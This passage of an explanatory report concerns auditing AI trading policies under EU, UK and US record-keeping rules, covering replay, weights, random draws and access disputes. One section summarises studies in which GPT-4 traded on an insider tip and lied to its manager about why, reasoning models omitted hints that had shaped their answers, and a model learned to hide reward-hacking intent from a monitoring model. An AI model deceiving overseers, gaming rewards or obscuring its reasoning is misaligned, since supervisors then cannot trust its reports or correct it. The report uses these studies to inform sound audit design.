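The orders themselves are easy to reconstruct. Under EU rules, a firm that trades at high frequency must record each order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years, according to the chapter *High-frequency algorithmic trading technique and final provisions*. The United Kingdom copied these rules into its own law when it left the EU. *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28*, published by the FCA, the UK's conduct supervisor, lists the required fields, which include the price, the displayed quantity, the quantity traded and the time, in a format that allows microseconds. One field comes close to recording a purpose, but it is only a "true" or "false" entry, filled in by the firm, for whether it sent the order as part of a market-making strategy.

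Two further fields hold codes of up to 50 characters, one identifying the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the other identifying whoever was responsible for executing the transaction. The execution field applies only to executed orders, so it would be empty for the 4,000-share order if nobody traded with it. The firm should still be able to say which algorithm sent the order, because RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind every order it sends to a venue.

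Trading venues keep their own order records for supervisors under RTS 24, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), and these also carry both codes. RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), requires firms to name the algorithm in transaction reports too, because whoever sets the conditions of an order may be responsible for market abuse. But transaction reports are less useful here because they describe only trades. A supervisor who had only these reports would see the sale of 1,000 shares but not the large order before it.

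The auditor also needs the order book as the policy received it. The exchange's log records the book at the exchange, but the policy acted on a copy that took time to arrive. Suppose the log shows 600 shares at the best bid and 200 at the best ask, but another 400 shares at the ask had been removed so recently that the update had not reached the firm. On Cartea and colleagues' measure, the book at the exchange had a tilt of 0.5, which counts as buy-heavy, while the policy's copy showed 600 shares on each side and a tilt of zero. An auditor who replayed the decision from the exchange's log would give the policy the wrong input.

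The policy's private inputs are even harder to recover. They include its inventory, its positions on other venues and forecasts from other models inside the firm. The AFM adds news, sentiment scores and feeds from several data vendors to this list, and warns that an audit trail can become incomplete or disappear at more points as a system gains components. The standard order fields record none of these inputs.

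RTS 6 requires a record of every material change to the trading software, showing who made it and when, who approved it and what kind of change it was. These items do not include a copy of the old weights. An entry such as "retrained on February data, approved by the head of desk" would cover most of them, but an auditor could not run the earlier policy from it.

When the policy chooses between actions by chance, the auditor needs the original random draw to reproduce a decision reliably. If the network gave the large order a probability of 3%, a hundred replays without the original random number would produce it about three times. Those replays would show that the order was possible but unusual, but would not confirm that the policy, rather than a fault elsewhere, had produced it. The probability is also worth logging because Hartline and colleagues' regret test requires it.

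Finally, a person or a risk control may have changed the outcome. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once in an emergency and to block orders above set sizes. A designated employee can let a blocked order through in exceptional circumstances. If a trader cancelled the 4,000 shares by hand, the auditor learns little about the policy from the cancellation. If the policy had tried to buy 10,000 shares a moment earlier and the firm's own controls blocked the order, the exchange's log would not include it because it never reached the exchange.

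| Item | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Order event | Recorded | Transaction reports leave out orders that never trade |
| Market as the policy saw it | Kept only by the firm | The venue's log shows the book at the venue, before any delay |
| Private inputs | Kept only by the firm | No standard field, and some inputs belong to vendors |
| Exact weights | Often lost | Change records describe an update without preserving the old version |
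| Random draw | Often lost | No standard field |
| Human intervention | Kept only by the firm | Blocked orders leave no trace at the venue |

There seems to be no public count of how many firms save old weights or random draws. Saying that these are "often lost" is therefore a judgement, based on the lack of any field for them and how easily a program overwrites them.

### Changes to the rules, and the American record

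These fields are unlikely to change soon. In its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), ESMA decided against amending either standard and began a wider review. The resulting *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends a single framework in which firms report each transaction once. ESMA expects the new system to take about five years, even if legislators move quickly.

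In the meantime, ESMA has listed some optional fields that supervisors will no longer prioritise, and the algorithm codes are not among them. Firms must still keep records for five years. However, ESMA intends to shorten the default period for correcting old transaction reports from five years to three, with exceptions for severe cases. If a firm had reported one algorithm's trades under another's code, the error might remain in a four-year-old report unless a supervisor asked for a correction.

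The United States has a more connected record of orders. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises US securities markets, ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report to it whenever an order for listed shares or options is created, received, routed, changed, cancelled or traded. A supervisor can therefore follow one order across several firms and venues, which is difficult with a single venue's log. The trail leaves out futures, so it would not have contained Coscia's copper orders. It would record the path of the 4,000-share order well, but it does not collect the weights or private inputs behind that order.

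### Replaying messages and replaying decisions

RTS 6 requires a firm's surveillance system to be able to "read, replay and analyse order and transaction data" after the event. The AFM describes the duty more broadly, as an ability to reconstruct trading decisions. For a hand-written rule, replaying the data is nearly the same as reconstructing the decisions, because anyone can apply the rule to the recorded market. But a firm with a learned policy could replay every message it sent that morning and still be unable to say whether the policy would post the large order again.

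Storage need not be an obstacle. If the market maker has 300 inputs of four bytes each and decides once a second, a trading day of 23,400 seconds produces about 28 megabytes. Five years of 250 trading days each produce about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A network of a million weights takes up four megabytes, so saving a new version after each trading day would add another five gigabytes over the five years. A firm that trades thousands of different shares at much higher speed would need far more storage, though it already stores large volumes of market data for research.

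The firm can check its replay by rerunning a whole day and comparing the results with the orders it sent. The few mismatches matter more than the overall match rate, because they may include the order the supervisor is asking about. Once the replay works, the auditor can set the inventory to zero at 10:14:07 and see whether the large order disappears.

### Missing inputs, moving weights and absent vendors

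When an input is missing, the auditor may attribute a motive that the policy didn't have. According to the exchange's records, the market maker held 1,000 surplus shares when it posted the order to buy 4,000, which looks like spoofing. If it had also sold 5,000 borrowed shares on another exchange, it was 4,000 short overall and had a good reason to buy. The sale may just have been its ordinary quote on the other side of the market. A supervisor with records from both exchanges could discover the short position. If the reason for buying was instead a private forecast that the price would rise, only the firm could show it.

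Records can also be incomplete because of continual learning, in which a policy keeps updating its weights while it trades. RTS 6 requires a record of who made each material change, but it is not obvious whom to name when the program changes itself. If the market maker updates after every step, the weights that produced the suspicious order existed for one second, and the firm may have saved only the versions from the start and end of the day. The auditor can give both versions the recorded inputs. If each assigns the large order a probability of about 3%, the missing version probably did too. But if the morning version assigns it 1% and the evening version 30%, the policy changed a great deal during the day, and the auditor cannot tell how likely the order was at 10:14.

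Saving every version would take about 94 gigabytes a day for this small network. Saving the morning's weights together with the day's inputs, rewards and random numbers in their original order would take less space, and an auditor could then rerun the learning up to 10:14:07. The log would have to be complete, because one missing input would make every later version slightly wrong.

The European Commission requires a firm to have sufficient knowledge of the software it buys or outsources, and the necessary documentation. Yet the AFM warns that firms may be unable to reconstruct events if a vendor does not provide enough logging, version control or access to source data. If a vendor replaces a hosted language model, the firm may be unable to run the version that made its earlier trades. Even an unchanged hosted model may give different answers to the same input. The firm has to address these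 problems in the contract, for instance by requiring the vendor to identify the exact version behind each answer and keep it available for as long as the firm must keep its order records.

### States too rare to appear

A complete record can still be uninformative about conditions that did not occur while the policy was trading. Suppose a certain kind of market stress happens on one trading day in 250, independently of other days. The probability that it is absent from a 60-day record is

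$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{250}\right)^{60} \approx 0.79.$$

An auditor with three months of orders (60 trading days) would therefore have a 79% chance of never seeing how the policy behaves under this stress. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the auditor would need 748 trading days, or about three years. Stressful days tend to come in clusters. If they always came in pairs, with the same average frequency, the chance of missing them in 60 days would rise to about 89%.

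Retraining adds to the problem. The firm's five-year archive would probably contain about five days with this kind of stress, but if the firm retrains every night, a different version of the policy traded on each of them. Each version would trade for only one day, with a 0.4% chance that the stress occurs that day.

The auditor can run more trials in a simulator, where the question becomes how much comfort to take from finding nothing. If a policy breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of no violation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

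$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0003.$$

After 10,000 trials without a violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a policy that decides once a second could still break the rule seven times in a trading day. To lower the bound to one violation a day, the auditor would need about 70,000 clean trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the market the policy will face. Ten thousand consecutive seconds from one calm day are nowhere near 10,000 independent trials, and they provide no evidence about a crash. The auditor can run 10,000 simulated crashes instead, but the bound then applies only to simulated crashes. A policy may also behave differently during testing, or its developers may have built it to resist inference.

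### Explanations that a model writes for itself

A language model that trades can leave another record, its written explanations of its orders. Because the same model produces both the orders and the explanations, an auditor should store and assess the explanations separately from the inputs and actions, even if an explanation appears to answer the supervisor's question in plain words.

In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a firm that badly needed better results. A colleague passed on a tip about a coming merger, although management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading. The model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. In its private notes, it had discussed the tip and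 the need to hide it. An auditor could have discovered the deception from these notes, but the report to the manager alone would have given a false account of the trade.

Developers have since trained models newer than GPT-4 to reason at length before they answer, but longer reasoning does not guarantee a fuller account of how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

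If trading models were equally reticent, an explanation that left out a tip would be weak evidence that the tip had played no part. Suppose an illegal tip causes one trade in ten, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. Among the trades whose explanations do not mention it, the share that the tip caused is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

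An explanation that mentioned the tip would give the auditor a strong lead, but one that didn't would lower the auditor's estimate only from 10% to 7.7%.

The firm's own training can make the reasoning text less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A second model, used as a monitor, caught much more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the first model eventually learned to cheat without writing about it. A trading firm that penalised any mention of manipulation might get the same result. An auditor should therefore check whether the training reward depended on the reasoning text as well as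 on the trades.

Reasoning text can also fail to reveal collusion, as the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 sellers showed. The AFM advises against treating a language model's output as evidence for compliance purposes unless it is traceable to source data and a person has reviewed it. This advice concerns models that write reports or monitor trading, but the reasons for it are at least as strong when a model explains its own orders.

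An auditor can test a model's explanation by changing the input it cites. If the model writes that it bought because volatility had fallen, the auditor can raise the volatility figure and rerun the decision several times. If the model still buys as often but now gives another reason, the fall in volatility probably didn't cause the original purchase. This test requires the exact inputs and the version of the model that made the decision. A saved explanation isn't enough, nor is a summary that the vendor returns in place of the full reasoning.

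### The dispute over deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query an AI system may miss failures that someone with the weights could find. With the weights, an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that cause bad behaviour, examine the internal computation, and train the system further to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues that auditors should see material about how the developers built and tested the system, such as code, data and internal evaluations.

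Their argument is about AI systems in general, and it is stronger for some audits than for others. Experiments with planted objectives have shown that access to the weights does not guarantee that an auditor will find what a model optimises for. To explain a single order, the auditor may not need to hold the weights, as long as the firm runs the right version of the model on the right inputs and the auditor can verify this.

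Firms have reasonable grounds for resisting broader access. Someone who steals a trading policy's weights can run it, and a rival who knows how it reacts to the order book can trade against it. Even query access carries some risk, because someone who collects enough of the policy's outputs can train a copy.

The best-known dispute over such access concerned hand-written code. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required many automated traders to keep their source code in a repository and open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. The industry objected that the code was among its most valuable property, that a subpoena gave owners a chance to contest a demand, and that a government agency might not keep the code safe from hackers. In 2016 the CFTC proposed a compromise requiring its staff to have either a subpoena or a special call approved by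 the commissioners. Opponents still objected, and the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020.

For a learned policy, the two sides would have had to argue about access to the weights instead. The source code might contain little more than the instructions for running the network, so the CFTC would have learned little from inspecting it. The weights are much more useful for reconstruction, but their theft would also do the firm more harm.

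By contrast, MiFID II allows European supervisors to require a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies, trading parameters and main controls, and to ask for further information about its systems at any time. If a firm outsources its compliance work, the European Commission requires it to give the contractor the same access to information as its own compliance staff would have, and the contractor must protect the privacy of the data. This weakens the claim that no outsider can safely see such material, though it does not give outside auditors a general right of access.

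One compromise is to keep the policy on the firm's premises. The auditor would bring a list of market states to a secure room, watch the firm run the policy on them, and take away only the outputs relevant to the case. RTS 6 allows a firm to use a test environment supplied by a trading venue or vendor, so a neutral venue could host the session if the auditor did not trust the firm's computers.

The auditor would still need to know that the firm had not substituted a better-behaved policy. Cryptographic hashes could help. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can recover the weights from it. Each night, the firm would send the supervisor hashes of its current weights and that day's input log. In July, it would have to produce files that match the hashes from March. A match would show that nobody had changed the files since, but it would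 not prove that these weights had done the trading. To check that, the auditor could rerun the whole day and compare the results with the venue's order record, which the firm does not control.

Under this arrangement, the supervisor would hold no trade secrets and could limit demands for the weights to cases that a replay cannot settle. A firm that rents a hosted model would need its vendor to take part, because the firm cannot fingerprint weights it has never held.
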